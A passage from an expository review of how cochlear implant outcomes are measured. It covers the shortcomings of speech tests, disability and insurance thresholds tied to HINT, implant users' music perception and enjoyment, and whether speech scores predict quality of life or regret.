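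The voices are limited too. HINT has one talker and AzBio has four, all recorded for the purpose. Shafiro and colleagues note that researchers have developed tests with varied talkers, accents and dialects, including a sentence test called PRESTO, but that few have reached clinics. Real conversation also gives listeners little time, because they must work out what someone meant while planning a reply.

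The main tests don't measure lipreading, the benefit that users named most often in the two Iowa surveys. The City University of New York sentences allow testing with and without a view of the talker's face, but the battery doesn't include them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, masks made speech much harder to follow for people with hearing loss, which suggests how much they normally depend on seeing the talker's mouth.

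Accuracy scores also leave out effort. Two people may both repeat 90% of a sentence list correctly, one easily and the other with so much concentration that an hour of conversation is exhausting. Researchers can estimate the difference by timing responses or by measuring the pupils, which widen with mental effort. In one study by members of Shafiro's team, implant users worked harder to understand some talkers than others, even though they understood them all about equally well.

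Researchers use phone surveys to study communication outside the laboratory, prompting participants throughout the day to report where they are, whether they are using their device and how well they are communicating. These answers depend less on memory than answers to a questionnaire about the past month. In a 2021 study, implant users with lower sentence scores spent more time at home and less time in conversation than users with higher scores. Unlike listeners with normal hearing, implant users also reported relying on strategies such as watching faces.

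This finding partly supports the speech tests, because it links laboratory scores to how people live. But it can't show which causes which. Poor hearing may keep people at home, or people who talk less may get less practice. The finding also suggests a problem with any measure that relies on users' reports, since someone who has stopped going to restaurants may have few bad experiences to record.

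In studies during the pandemic, implant users were in quieter places than before and reported understanding speech better and with less effort. The quieter surroundings are enough to explain the change without any improvement in their hearing. Phone reports therefore need to record the surroundings as well as how well the user understood speech, and booth tests with controlled noise remain useful alongside them.

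### Why clinics kept the old tests

In 1984 the hearing researcher Brian Walden observed that new speech tests kept appearing but none became widely accepted. Without a universally accepted alternative, Walden wrote, "clinicians and researchers are likely to resort to old, familiar approaches". Shafiro and colleagues, who quote the passage, think it applies just as well four decades later.

Clinics have kept the old tests partly out of habit and partly because changing them would make results harder to compare. A clinic that has tested patients with CNC words for twenty years can compare this year's patients with all the earlier ones, and researchers can pool its results with those of other clinics. Long use of word tests also lets researchers measure how much implants have improved. The average score is around 60%, about double what users of the first Nucleus implants achieved.

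Changing tests interrupts this record unless the same people take both tests. When the Social Security Administration asked the National Academies to convert scores on other tests into HINT scores, the committee could not. Too few large studies had compared HINT with other tests directly, and HINT's ceiling would have made the converted scores hard to interpret anyway. Gifford and colleagues had made such a comparison, but with a few hundred people at most.

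Clinics also have limited time for testing. The 2011 battery had a full protocol and a shorter one for busy clinics. The 2024 version starts from the short protocol and adds tests only when a clinician needs more information. Testing at home could provide more time. Shafiro and colleagues have developed a battery of 17 tests that patients can take remotely, including tests of environmental sounds, emotion in voices and digits in noise, but researchers have used it more than clinics have.

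Even good testing methods spread slowly. Gantz and Tyler had called for recorded tests long before, but surveys in the late 1990s found that more than two thirds of audiologists routinely read the words aloud. A 2008 comparison of 32 ears found that scores for live and recorded voices differed significantly in 23, and by 80 percentage points in one case.

The small set of tests in common use also shapes proposals for new sets. In *Factors to Describe the Outcome Characteristics of a CI Recipient*, researchers tested implant users on German words, numbers and sentences, including sentences with noise from the side. They proposed a minimum set of one-syllable words, quieter words or numbers, and a questionnaire, but left out the noise tests they had used.

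### Thresholds for surgery and payment

Once regulators or insurers write a test score into a rule, replacing the test affects who gets treatment. In the first US trials, adults had to score 0% on open-set sentences to receive an implant. By 2020 the least restrictive label for conventional adult candidates allowed scores of up to 50% on sentences in the ear to be implanted and up to 60% in the best-aided condition. In a trial the FDA approved in 2017, the cut-offs for the two ears were 40% and 50%, on words instead of sentences.

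A speech-test percentage means little without the test conditions. A hearing-aid user might repeat 75% of sentences correctly in quiet but only 40% when the speech is 5 dB louder than background noise. Under a 50% limit, that person would qualify for an implant if tested in noise but not if tested in quiet. *Effect of speech recognition test presentation on cochlear implant user performance* describes this gap in Brazil's rules. The health ministry requires candidates to score below set percentages, but its 2014 ordinance doesn't specify whether to use live or recorded speech, test in quiet or noise, or score words or whole sentences.

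Under the 2024 US battery, each clinic sets its own cut-off on CNC words, and published studies support values from 40% to 60%. But many insurers still specify a sentence score, so an audiologist who has already decided from the word score may have to run a sentence test as well before the insurer will pay for the operation. An older type of test can therefore stay in use after clinicians have stopped relying on it for their own decisions.

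### A disability rule tied to HINT

The clearest case is the Social Security Administration's lists of conditions severe enough to qualify a person for disability benefits regardless of age, education or work experience. The agency updated the medical criteria in the hearing section in June 2010 (Federal Register, 2010). The revision took effect that August, two years after Gifford and colleagues documented HINT's ceiling, and the profession dropped HINT in 2011.

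The Social Security Administration's *Special Senses and Speech* (2017) treats adults as disabled for one year after a first implant. After that, they meet the listing only if they score 60% or less on HINT in quiet. People without implants can qualify by scoring 40% or less on one-syllable words, so the two groups take tests of quite different difficulty.

The rule also sets the volume at 60 dB HL. Zero on this scale is the faintest level that people with normal hearing can detect. The National Academies consider the scale inappropriate for speech played through a loudspeaker, and they equate ordinary conversation with about 40 dB HL. By that conversion, the rule requires speech about 20 dB louder than conversation, between a loud voice and a shout.

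Daniel would score 99% in quiet, far too high to meet the listing, though he might understand only a third of what colleagues said in a busy workplace. He could still qualify at a later stage, when the agency considers what work he can do. But the listing is meant to identify severe cases quickly, and it does that badly if the test is too easy.

In 2021 the National Academies advised the agency to test everyone with one-syllable words, with a cut-off of 40%. By then nobody was selling HINT, and clinics outside large medical centres had trouble obtaining it. The proposal would remove the ceiling, but the committee recommended testing in quiet rather than in noise, partly because that was standard clinical practice.

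The agency has not adopted the change. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) extended the hearing rules to June 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Extension of Expiration Dates for 13 Body System Listings* (2025) then extended them to 6 June 2031, without substantive changes. The agency said it intended to update the rules as quickly as possible but might not do so before they expired. A March 2026 printout of its staff instructions, *Evaluating Continuing Disability Review (CDR) Claims for Beneficiaries with Cochlear Implants*, still requires a HINT score of 60% or less.

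### Did the tests drift?

HINT was outgrown. Its recordings were the same in 2008 as in 1994, and a given score in quiet still meant about the same level of hearing, but implants got better and surgeons accepted patients who could hear more to begin with. People often say that a measure has "drifted" from its purpose, but that word fits HINT less well. An instrument drifts when its readings change while the thing it measures stays the same, as when a kitchen scale slowly begins to show too much.

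People did change some of the ways they used the tests. Clinics ran a noise test without the noise, changed the loudness, and sometimes had clinicians speak the test aloud instead of playing the recording. People also came to interpret the scores differently. In the early 1990s, a user who repeated 95% of simple sentences in quiet was an exceptional success, and it was reasonable to expect that person to do well elsewhere. By 2008 so many users did this that the score was a poor guide to how they managed in a crowd.

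When users outgrow a test, it is fairly easy to replace. The profession replaced HINT within three years of the 2008 study, whereas ICIT cites an average of 17 years for medical research to reach common practice. Accents, lipreading and effort are a different problem, because the standard tests have never covered them. This omission mattered less when most users could hardly understand speech by ear in any conditions. As users improved, more of their remaining difficulties arose in situations that harder sentences from the same loudspeaker would not reproduce.

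## Why did music lag so far behind speech?

The standard US test batteries have never included music, although many people who get an implant hope to hear it again. *Music Engineering as a Novel Strategy for Enhancing Music Enjoyment* (Kohlberg, Mancuso and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys in which 30% to 37% of users said they would have the operation for music alone. Many users are disappointed. Some hear music as discordant or as noise, even though they understand speech well.

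One possible reason is that researchers judged implants by speech and so did little about music. Another is that a row of electrodes in the cochlea cannot convey music well, whatever researchers measure.

### What happens to a note

A sung or played note consists of a fundamental frequency and a series of harmonics at two, three, four times that frequency and so on. The fundamental sets the pitch. The relative strength of the harmonics strongly affects the timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet playing the same note. A healthy ear can separate the lower harmonics because each one excites a different place in the cochlea. The ear's nerve fibres also tend to fire in step with the sound wave, so the timing of the impulses carries information about pitch.

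An implant conveys both kinds of information badly. The simulation of implant hearing that Kohlberg and colleagues used has 15 bands, spaced evenly in pitch from 350 to 5,500 Hz. A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, raises the frequency by about 6%, and there are 12 semitones in an octave, which doubles it. The width of each band in semitones is therefore

12 × log₂(5,500 ÷ 350) ÷ 15 ≈ 3.2

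Two neighbouring notes often fall in the same frequency band. Listeners can still detect a small change in pitch from a shift in the balance between adjacent bands, but current spread blurs that balance. The few channels that act independently are enough for simple sentences in quiet, but music benefits from many more. *Music Perception Testing Reveals Advantages and Continued Challenges for Children* (Steel, Polonenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that in people with normal hearing, pitch and music perception keeps improving up to about 60 channels.

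The processor also discards most of the fine structure, and restoring it would help only with lower pitches. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* (Carlyon and Goehring, 2021) describes experiments with plain pulse trains on a single electrode that support Loeb's limit of about 300 pulses a second. Above that rate, users become much worse at telling pulse rates apart. The limit is roughly the D above middle C, so most of a soprano's range lies beyond it.

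Rhythm survives because it consists of fairly slow changes in loudness, which the envelope preserves. In one experiment that Steel and colleagues cite, adult users scored 88% when judging whether two sequences had the same rhythm. *Judgment of musical emotions after cochlear implantation in adults with progressive deafness* (Ambert-Dahan, Giraud and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on a standard battery of music tests, users scored close to chance when comparing melodies by pitch but did better on rhythm and metre.

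### Recognising tunes and instruments

The University of Washington's Clinical Assessment of Music Perception (CAMP) measures three of these abilities. For pitch, a computer plays two notes and the listener picks the higher one. The computer narrows the interval until the listener can no longer tell which is higher. For melody, the listener identifies 12 well-known tunes in which every note has the same length, so rhythm gives no clue. For timbre, the listener identifies eight instruments playing the same five notes.

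*Development and Validation of the University of Washington Clinical Assessment of Music* (Kang, Nimmons and colleagues, 2009) gave the test to 42 implant users and 10 people with normal hearing. *Behavioral and Subjective Music Perception and Appreciation in Adults with Hearing Aids* (Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz, 2026) gave the same three parts of the test to 10 implant users, 10 people with hearing aids and 20 hearing people.

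| Average result | Kang: implant | Kang: hearing | Fowler-Brookman: implant | Fowler-Brookman: hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest pitch step heard (semitones) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Melodies recognised | 25% | 88% | 44% | 82% |
| Instruments recognised | 45% | 94% | 52% | 88% |

Guessing would give about 8% on melodies and 12.5% on instruments. A threshold of three semitones would make it very hard to follow a tune. "Happy Birthday" begins with a repeated note and then moves by two, two, five and one semitones, and a listener with that threshold could reliably hear the direction of only the five-semitone leap.

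The later scores look better, but ten users, all under 50, are too few to show that implants improved. Users also differ enormously. In the 2009 study, one recognised none of the melodies and another recognised 94%. Ambert-Dahan and colleagues mention a 30-year-old amateur musician, deaf for three years before receiving two implants, who could hear whether a half-semitone step went up or down. *Music and Cochlear Implants* (Lehmann, Limb and Marozeau, 2021) lists such cases among the field's unanswered questions.

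### Where the fall in enjoyment comes from

Papers on music and implants often cite a fall in enjoyment from 8.7 out of 10 before deafness to 2.6 after implantation. The figures come from *Appreciation of music in adult patients with cochlear implants* (2003), a questionnaire study in one British programme. Of 45 users, 35 replied, and only 16 of those listened to music after implantation.

These figures compare life before deafness with life after surgery, so they don't show whether the hearing loss or the implant caused the decline. Two later studies that asked about the years in between indicate that, for most users, deafness caused the loss and the implant did not reverse it. In *Interactive Evaluation of a Music Preprocessing Scheme for Cochlear Implants*, users rated how often they had listened to music on a ten-point scale. The average was 8.6 before hearing loss, 5.0 after hearing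 loss but before the implant, and 5.4 with the implant. In *Understanding music with cochlear implants*, 38 people who had become deaf after learning to speak reported that their appreciation of music dropped sharply with hearing loss and rose only marginally after implantation.

The 2.6 rating also comes from a small, old sample, and other groups have been less negative. In *Changes in listening habits and quality of musical sound after cochlear implantation*, users rated music 60 on a scale from 0 (dislike) to 100 (like). All the "before" ratings in these studies rely on memory, and people may remember the music they lost as better than it was.

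People who became deaf before learning to speak have no such memory, or only a faint one. *Understanding music with cochlear implants* included 15 of them, who rated their appreciation of music about as highly as hearing people did. In *Music Appreciation of Cochlear Implant Users versus Normal Hearing Individuals*, Nasresfahani, Dasdar and colleagues (2022) asked 11 Iranian users aged 15 or over, nine of them deaf from early life, how important music was to them. The users averaged 8.7 out of 10, against 5.8 for 12 hearing relatives. The groups were tiny, and importance is not the same as enjoyment, but the result would be surprising if poor pitch perception alone spoiled music.

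### Hearing music accurately and enjoying it

The best evidence on whether users who perceive music more accurately also enjoy it more comes from *Clinical evaluation of music perception, appraisal and experience in cochlear implant users* (Drennan, Oleson and colleagues, 2015). Audiologists at 14 clinics in the United States and Canada gave 145 users CAMP and a questionnaire about their musical habits and enjoyment. CAMP scores had little or no relationship with how users rated music.

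Smaller studies agree, though they are weaker evidence than they may seem. Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz found no significant correlation between test scores and ratings among their ten implant users, but in a sample that size a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant. Karaman Demirel, Akbulut and colleagues (2025, *Exploring the Link Between Sound Quality Perception, Music Perception, Music Engagement*) tested how well 30 users could tell original recordings of Turkish songs from versions with the bass filtered out. Correlations between test scores and users' ratings of their musical lives ranged from −0.28 to 0.07, and none was significant. A sample of 30 could easily miss a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one.

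The link may be weak because a user can enjoy a song for its beat, its words, or the people they are with. People also have different standards. *Early Deafened, Late Implanted Cochlear Implant Users Appreciate Music More Than and Identify Music as Well as Postlingual Users* reported that the early-deafened group liked music more, although it identified music only about as well as the postlingual group.

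Implant users can also perceive some of the emotion in music. Ambert-Dahan and colleagues played short piano pieces to 13 users and 13 hearing people. The users were less accurate at recognising whether a piece was happy, frightening or sad, but their ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the pieces were did not differ significantly from the hearing listeners'. The researchers asked about the emotion in the music, not the listeners' own feelings, so this result doesn't show that the users enjoyed it.

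If accuracy and enjoyment are this loosely connected, adding a melody test to the clinic's set of tests would only partly correct the emphasis on words, because a melody score is itself a proxy for what most people want from music.

### Why no music test became routine

CAMP's developers made it for clinics. A patient can take it alone at a computer, and Nimmons, Kang and colleagues reported in *Clinical assessment of music perception in cochlear implant listeners* that it took under 45 minutes on average. Kang and colleagues found that repeated scores agreed well for pitch (coefficient 0.85) and melody (0.92) but less well for timbre (0.69). After their trial in 14 clinics, Drennan and colleagues concluded that CAMP and their questionnaire were feasible for routine use.

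Clinics did not adopt music tests. *The music-related quality of life* (Frosolini, Parrino and colleagues, 2022) explains that these tests need special equipment, trained staff and more time than ordinary hearing tests, and that their scores may not match what patients enjoy. A 45-minute music test is long for clinics that replaced a two-hour speech battery with a few word lists. It is also unclear what an audiologist should do for a patient who scores 25% on melodies, whereas a low word score can qualify someone for surgery.

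The Music-Related Quality of Life questionnaire (MuRQoL), published in 2017, avoids most of these problems. It has 18 questions about how often the user can do something, such as recognise the words in songs, and 18 matching questions about how important that ability is to them. Each answer is on a five-point scale. A clinician can plot the two answers against each other to find abilities the patient values but rarely manages, and aim training at those. Most of Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz's participants with implants or hearing aids finished it in under eight minutes.

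Most studies with the questionnaire find that implant users report much less musical ability than hearing people but value music about as highly. In Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz's study, implant users averaged 54 out of 100 for ability and 63 for importance, against 80 and 67 for hearing people. Frosolini and colleagues found a gap in importance as well, with medians out of 5 of 3.3 for implant users and 3.9 for hearing people. Their implant users were about 60 years old on average and their hearing participants were in their thirties, so age may explain some of that gap.

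In *The Music-Related Quality of Life (MuRQoL) Questionnaire*, Giarbini, Catalano and colleagues (2026) tested a German translation of the questionnaire, following Turkish, Italian and Spanish ones. They report that no single music measure is yet widely accepted in clinics or research. Many researchers write their own questions for each study, which makes results hard to compare or pool. The questionnaire takes eight minutes, so lack of time can't be the main reason clinics don't use it. A more likely reason is that no decisions depend on the answers. Insurers ask for word or sentence scores, and Lehmann and colleagues wonder how anyone can argue for time on music when resources for speech are already severely limited.

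### What researchers have tried

The most direct remedy is to restore the missing timing to the signal. MED-EL's fine-structure strategy sends a short burst of pulses each time the sound wave in a low-frequency channel crosses zero, so the timing of the bursts follows the wave. Kohlberg and colleagues cite two studies that compared it with ordinary envelope coding and found no difference in how much users enjoyed music. Carlyon and Goehring found no strong evidence of a consistent benefit for speech either. They suggest that current spread is partly responsible, because the bursts in different channels are not synchronized and each nerve fibre responds to a mixture of them.

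A strategy called F0Mod estimates the fundamental frequency of a sound and strengthens and weakens the pulses in every channel together at that rate. In two studies it improved users' judgements of pitch and melody, though the participants knew which strategy they were hearing.

Audiologists can also change which frequencies each electrode carries. Electrodes often sit nearer the middle ear than the natural place for their frequencies, which can make sounds seem too high. Anatomy-based fitting adjusts the frequency bands to the position of the electrodes. In *Can anatomy-based fitting improve musical perception in adult cochlear implant users?*, users with this fitting scored no better overall on MuRQoL than users with the default settings, and rated their perception of music slightly lower.

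Residual natural hearing helps much more. *Effects of Low Frequency Residual Hearing on Music Perception and Psychoacoustic Abilities* reports an average pitch threshold of 0.81 semitones for six children who could still hear low frequencies acoustically. The 145 adults in Drennan and colleagues' study averaged 2.95 semitones. The gap is large, though the studies and age groups differ. Better hearing still may not improve users' musical lives. In Karaman Demirel and colleagues' study, the eight users with a hearing aid in the other ear noticed missing bass better than the 22 without one, but the two groups gave similar answers on MuRQoL.

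Training improves the skills people practise. *Children's identification of familiar songs from pitch and timing cues* cites work in which adult users became better at recognising familiar tunes and rising and falling patterns of notes after between a week and two months of practice. Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz describe a trial in which pitch training improved melody recognition and music therapy improved emotion recognition, but neither changed quality of life. They also cite studies in which training increased enjoyment.

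*Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* (Younan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining music training with better device programming. Training has a lot to overcome, because hearing singers constantly correct small errors in their own pitch, while implant users' voices respond only to errors of about six semitones, or half an octave.

Another approach is to change the music. Kohlberg and colleagues took 20 seconds of a country song, "Milk Cow Blues", and made 20 versions with different combinations of its voice and instruments. Nine implant users rated the original the least pleasant, at 5.4 out of 10. They rated versions with a single instrument or voice about 22% higher on average, or a little over one point. A group of 16 hearing people preferred the original to the stripped-down versions.

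The hearing people also listened to the song through the implant simulation and rated the original only 0.7 for pleasantness. Actual users liked it far better, so a simulation that a hearing person finds unbearable may not reflect how users hear music. Simplifying the song also had limited benefit for users, who did not find the simpler versions significantly more natural or more like music. The experiment covered only one short clip.

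Simplifying music does not seem to make the notes themselves clearer. Steel and colleagues changed a children's music test by removing the piano melodies, because implant users hear piano pitch poorly, and by shifting some of the other melodies up two octaves or down one. The 14 children with two implants who took the changed test scored no better than similar children had on the original.

### Did measuring speech hold music back?

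Speech guided the design of implants. Loeb based his minimum number of channels on what speech requires. According to a clinical guide from the University of Iowa, designers aimed to convey the features of speech most important for understanding, and implants do not represent pitch and timbre accurately. Lehmann and colleagues write that decades of research and development, including in signal processing and rehabilitation, focused mainly on speech.

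Researchers also compared new designs by speech scores. Around 2000, the company Cochlear introduced a coding strategy called ACE, which raised the pulse rate in each channel from 250 to 900 a second. In one trial, 12 new users scored 8.8 percentage points higher with ACE than with its predecessor on sentences in babble, but 7 to 8 points lower on vowels. Carlyon and Goehring conclude from this and two other trials that ACE may be slightly better on some speech tests. They concentrated on studies of speech because of its importance for education, work and social life, so their review can't show whether anyone compared the strategies on music.

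F0Mod is the best candidate for an improvement that the emphasis on speech may have kept from users. It helped with melody but not with speech, and in 2021 Carlyon and Goehring still listed it as experimental. But manufacturers sold other strategies that had not clearly improved speech. Advanced Bionics uses current steering, which divides current between two neighbouring electrodes to produce pitches between them. Trials found no significant benefit for speech, though it saves power. Fine-structure coding, which was an attempt to supply what music needs, also reached the market. A lack of improvement in speech therefore did not automatically keep a strategy out of products. In any case, two unblinded studies would be weak evidence for adopting F0Mod.

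Physics and biology explain most of the gap in accuracy. The limit near 300 pulses a second appears even when researchers bypass the speech processor and stimulate a single electrode, so a different coding strategy would not have removed it. Returning the current through neighbouring electrodes has narrowed its spread only modestly in people, partly because the sound is then too quiet unless researchers raise the current, which excites more distant nerve fibres again.

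Researchers had a strong motive to make channels narrower, because this should help users follow speech in noise as well as music. But for years clinics tested speech mostly in quiet, where a handful of channels is enough, and this weakened the motive. That may have slowed the work somewhat, but the disappointing results since then suggest that an earlier start would not have solved the problem.

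The emphasis on speech probably did more harm to enjoyment. Kohlberg and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had altered a particular piece of music to see whether implant users would like it better. Their experiment needed a multitrack recording and nine listeners, so researchers could have done something similar decades earlier. MuRQoL appeared 33 years after the FDA approved the first implant. The effect of existing coding strategies on enjoyment is also poorly understood. In *Effect of Sound Coding Strategies on Music Perception with a Cochlear Implant*, six users of one strategy rated music 4.5 out of 5 for pleasantness, while 15 users of another rated it 3.5. The participants' usual strategies weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may have nothing to do with the coding.

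Putting speech first was reasonable while most users depended on lipreading, because being unable to talk with your family is a more urgent problem than being unable to enjoy a song. Neglecting music became harder to justify once many users could repeat nearly every simple sentence in quiet, as Gifford and colleagues found in 2008.

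## Do speech scores predict whether users are satisfied?

Implant users' enjoyment of music depends very little on how accurately they hear it. Their overall satisfaction with the implant may likewise depend little on their speech scores. Someone who repeats 80% of words correctly in a hearing test might regret the operation, while someone who repeats 40% might be delighted. Researchers have compared speech scores with questionnaires about quality of life, satisfaction and regret. Many found a weak link or none, but some found a moderate one, and several weaknesses in the research could make the link look weaker than it is.

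### The pooled correlation

In 2018 McRackan and colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 13 articles covering 715 implant users. It compared speech scores with questionnaires about hearing-related quality of life. The correlation was 0.21 for words in quiet and 0.24 for sentences, so speech scores explained at most about 6% of the variation in users' ratings. Lin and colleagues' figure of 0.24 appears to come from this analysis. The questionnaires were older than CIQOL, which McRackan's group developed later.

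Users' quality of life rose by 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations after surgery on questionnaires about hearing or implants. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average user rated their quality of life higher after surgery than about 95% of patients had before it.

*Meta-analysis of Cochlear Implantation Outcomes* (McRackan, Bauschard and colleagues, 2017), a companion analysis, found that patients improved by only 0.79 standard deviations on general health questionnaires. That is unsurprising, because many of the questions concern things an implant can't change, such as pain and eyesight.

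Surprisingly, speech scores correlated slightly better with general health (0.32 to 0.40) than with hearing-related quality of life. If the link were weak only because questionnaires ask about things a word test can't predict, such as back pain, the general health questionnaires should have had the lower correlations. One possible explanation is that people with good health and sharp memories do better on speech tests and also rate their lives higher, regardless of how much the implant helps them. One small study of 24 users found a correlation of 0.83, while three other studies using the same questionnaire found correlations between 0.25 and 0.34.

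The pooled figures for general health may also be too high, because McRackan and colleagues could not include the many studies that reported no significant correlation but did not give its value.

### Who regrets the operation

In *Determinants of Cochlear Implant Satisfaction and Decisional Regret*, Shannon, Schvartz-Leyzac and colleagues (2023) asked users directly whether they were glad they had the surgery, which a questionnaire about daily life doesn't show. (This is Christian Shannon, not the Shannon of the 1995 listening experiment.) They invited 128 adults who had become deaf after learning to speak, and 39 replied. The average age was 71, and users had had their implants for a little over two years on average.

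The participants filled in two questionnaires. One measured satisfaction with the device, including its sound, cost and appearance. The other had five statements about the decision to have the operation, and the researchers converted the responses to a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. They counted 20 or more as significant regret, and 11 of the 38 people who completed this questionnaire (29%) scored that high.

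The cut-off is quite low. Someone who agrees, but not strongly, on every item that the decision was right scores 25. The 11 averaged 43, so most of them were probably less happy than that. The table compares their average results with those of the other 27. The clinic had recorded speech and CIQOL scores before and after surgery, and had asked patients before surgery what CIQOL scores they expected to reach.

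| Average result | Little or no regret (27 people) | Significant regret (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on CNC words (percentage points) | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Gain on AzBio sentences in quiet (percentage points) | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| Gain in overall CIQOL score | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Gain in CIQOL entertainment score | 24.8 | 1.3 |
| Overall CIQOL score compared with what they had expected | 5.3 below | 19.0 below |

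People with significant regret improved almost as much as the others at recognising speech, but their quality of life barely changed. The pattern for satisfaction was similar. Word scores rose by 50.5 points among the more satisfied users and 47.9 among the less satisfied, and the less satisfied gained slightly more on sentences. Three patients had large gains in word recognition but low satisfaction and significant regret, while two others had modest gains and were content.

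Shannon and colleagues conclude that clinics should help patients form realistic expectations. But their averages suggest that the two groups had expected about the same improvement. The regretful group gained 3.2 points and ended 19.0 short of what they had expected, while the others gained 17.1 and ended 5.3 short, so both groups had expected to gain about 22 points. Both totals are approximate because some patients had incomplete records. Better counselling might have spared some people disappointment, but the main difference between the groups was how much their lives improved.

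Patients tend to expect too much from cochlear implants. McRackan's *Discrepancies between expected and actual cochlear implant-related functional outcomes* followed 60 adults and found that their average expectations before surgery were higher than their overall quality-of-life scores a year later.

The study of regret is too small to rule out an effect of speech. Cohen's d, a common measure for comparing groups, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the gain in words, d was 0.31 in the expected direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.12. That interval includes a large effect of speech on regret, no effect, and a moderate effect in the opposite direction. Reliably detecting a d of 0.31 would take about 165 people in each group. For the gain in overall quality of life, d was 0.79, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.53 that overlaps heavily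 with the interval for words.

The 30% who replied may also differ from the rest, because people who are very pleased or very unhappy have more reason to answer a survey about regret. The 29% could therefore be too high or too low. All 39 participants were white. The speech tests were in quiet only, which leaves out the situations where many users struggle most.

Another result suggests that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. The correlation between satisfaction and regret was only −0.14. The group was so small that the true figure could be as strong as about −0.4, but even that is weaker than one would expect between two measures of contentment. A person can dislike the device's cost and appearance and still think getting it was the right decision.

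### Sound quality as a rival explanation

Berg, Birky and colleagues (2025), in *Sound quality, not speech recognition, explains cochlear implant-related quality of life outcomes*, tested a different explanation, sound quality, which they define as a listener's reaction to a sound, including how clear, natural or distorted it seems. Some implant users hear something close to white noise, while others report nearly natural sound.

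A user could score well on a speech test despite hearing poor sound, because listeners can use their knowledge of language to work out words from a rough signal. Someone might repeat every word of a sentence correctly and still find the voice harsh or mechanical, and the score would not reflect this.

The 41 participants, whose average age was 57, took part at home on their own computers. They heard words and sentences in quiet, some spoken with foreign accents, and then in noise that became louder or softer depending on their answers. They rated sound quality with 18 items from the Speech, Spatial and Qualities of Hearing Scale and completed the 35-item CIQOL profile.

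Sound-quality ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with overall quality of life. The correlation was strongest for communication (0.65) and weaker for entertainment (0.39) and social life (0.35). Sound quality was only weakly related to speech scores, and the one significant correlation was with sentences in noise. The researchers then used regression to predict overall quality of life from sound quality and four speech scores together, and to estimate how much each added when the others stayed fixed. Only sound quality was a significant predictor, and each extra point on its ten-point scale was associated with 2.67 more points of overall quality of life.

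The study's most quoted figure is that sound quality explains 32% of the variation in quality of life. In fact, 32% is the share explained by all five predictors together, including the speech scores. Sound quality alone explains 0.51 squared, or 26%. Adding predictors to a regression always raises the share it explains in the sample, even if they are useless. The usual adjustment for this, with five predictors and 41 people, brings 32% down to about 22%:

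1 − (1 − 0.32) × 40 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.22

The researchers measured sound quality and quality of life at about the same time, so the study cannot show which causes which, although AIP Publishing's press release said that sound quality "leads to" the variation in users' quality of life. Better sound may make life easier, but someone whose life is going well may also rate the sound more highly.

The same people also gave both ratings, in answer to similar questions. Both questionnaires cover listening effort, and CIQOL's communication section has almost the same questions as the sound-quality items about whether other people's voices sound clear and natural. Some of the correlation must come from people giving the same answer twice. Mood could add to it, because a cheerful person may give high ratings on any questionnaire. Speech scores have neither advantage, so this comparison favoured sound quality.

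The speech scores had other disadvantages. Participants used their own loudspeakers and set the volume by ear, which adds random error. Several missed one of the tests, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. A study of 41 people would detect a true correlation of 0.24 only about one time in three. The regression could also hide a real effect of understanding speech. If following conversation in noise makes the sound seem clearer, and clearer sound makes people happier, then holding sound quality fixed removes that part of the benefit of understanding speech.

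Sound quality may still matter. It correlated positively with quality of life among users with two implants, users with an implant and a hearing aid, and users with one implant alone, though the last group had only six people. This evidence justifies measuring sound quality in larger trials, but it does not support the claim in the paper's title that sound quality matters and speech recognition does not.

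The question also needs an experiment. Researchers could change the processor settings for a random half of a group and measure sound quality, speech and quality of life some months later. If quality of life rose with sound quality while speech scores stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that sound quality affects users' lives in ways speech scores miss.

### Studies that do find a link

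The largest recent study of older users, *Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation in Older Adults* (Bao, Walia and colleagues, 2025), did find a correlation between speech scores and CIQOL. Among 156 people who received their implants at 65 or older, the correlation was 0.41 for AzBio sentences in quiet and 0.54 in noise at +10 dB. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for age, a screening test of mental ability and how long patients had had hearing loss, though only 56 people had complete data for this analysis.

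The link may be stronger in this study because patients listened with both ears in their everyday arrangement and because the better predictor included noise. Lin and colleagues found that patients' ratings follow the better ear, so a test of the implanted ear alone may not measure what matters to them. In *Assessing Cognitive Abilities in High-Performing Cochlear Implant Users*, sentence scores correlated significantly (0.52) with a questionnaire about the benefit of surgery when users listened in their best arrangement, but not when they used only their first implant.

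Even a correlation of 0.54 is of limited use for predicting an individual patient's quality of life. In Bao and colleagues' study, CIQOL scores had a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A clinician who guessed the average for every patient would typically be off by about that much, and one who used the speech score in noise would be off by about 8.3 points.

Regret was also related to speech recognition in a larger sample. In *Post-operative patient perception of decisional regret in cochlear implant recipients*, Prentiss, Snapp and colleagues (2024) surveyed 173 users at two US universities. Of these users, 58% had no regret, 27% had mild regret and 15% had moderate to strong regret. Of the factors they examined, which included age, duration of deafness and length of implant use, only poor speech recognition after surgery made regret significantly more likely.

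This result is compatible with the small difference in Shannon and colleagues' table, where regretful patients had also gained slightly less speech recognition. Prentiss and colleagues' sample was more than four times as large, so it could detect smaller effects. The studies also measured speech differently, since Prentiss and colleagues used the score after surgery and Shannon and colleagues used the gain. A patient who rises from 0% to 30% has gained a lot but still can't understand much speech.

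Smaller studies have reported results ranging from no link to a strong one. İkiz Bozsoy and Parlak Kocabay found a strong positive correlation between speech scores and an implant-specific questionnaire in 21 users in Turkey. In *Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation*, the correlation was 0.38 in people with long-term deafness. Moberly (2017) reported in *Relating quality of life to outcomes and predictors* that sentence recognition, both by ear alone and with the speaker's face visible, correlated with quality of life but explained only a small fraction of it. Identifying environmental sounds did not correlate significantly with quality of life.

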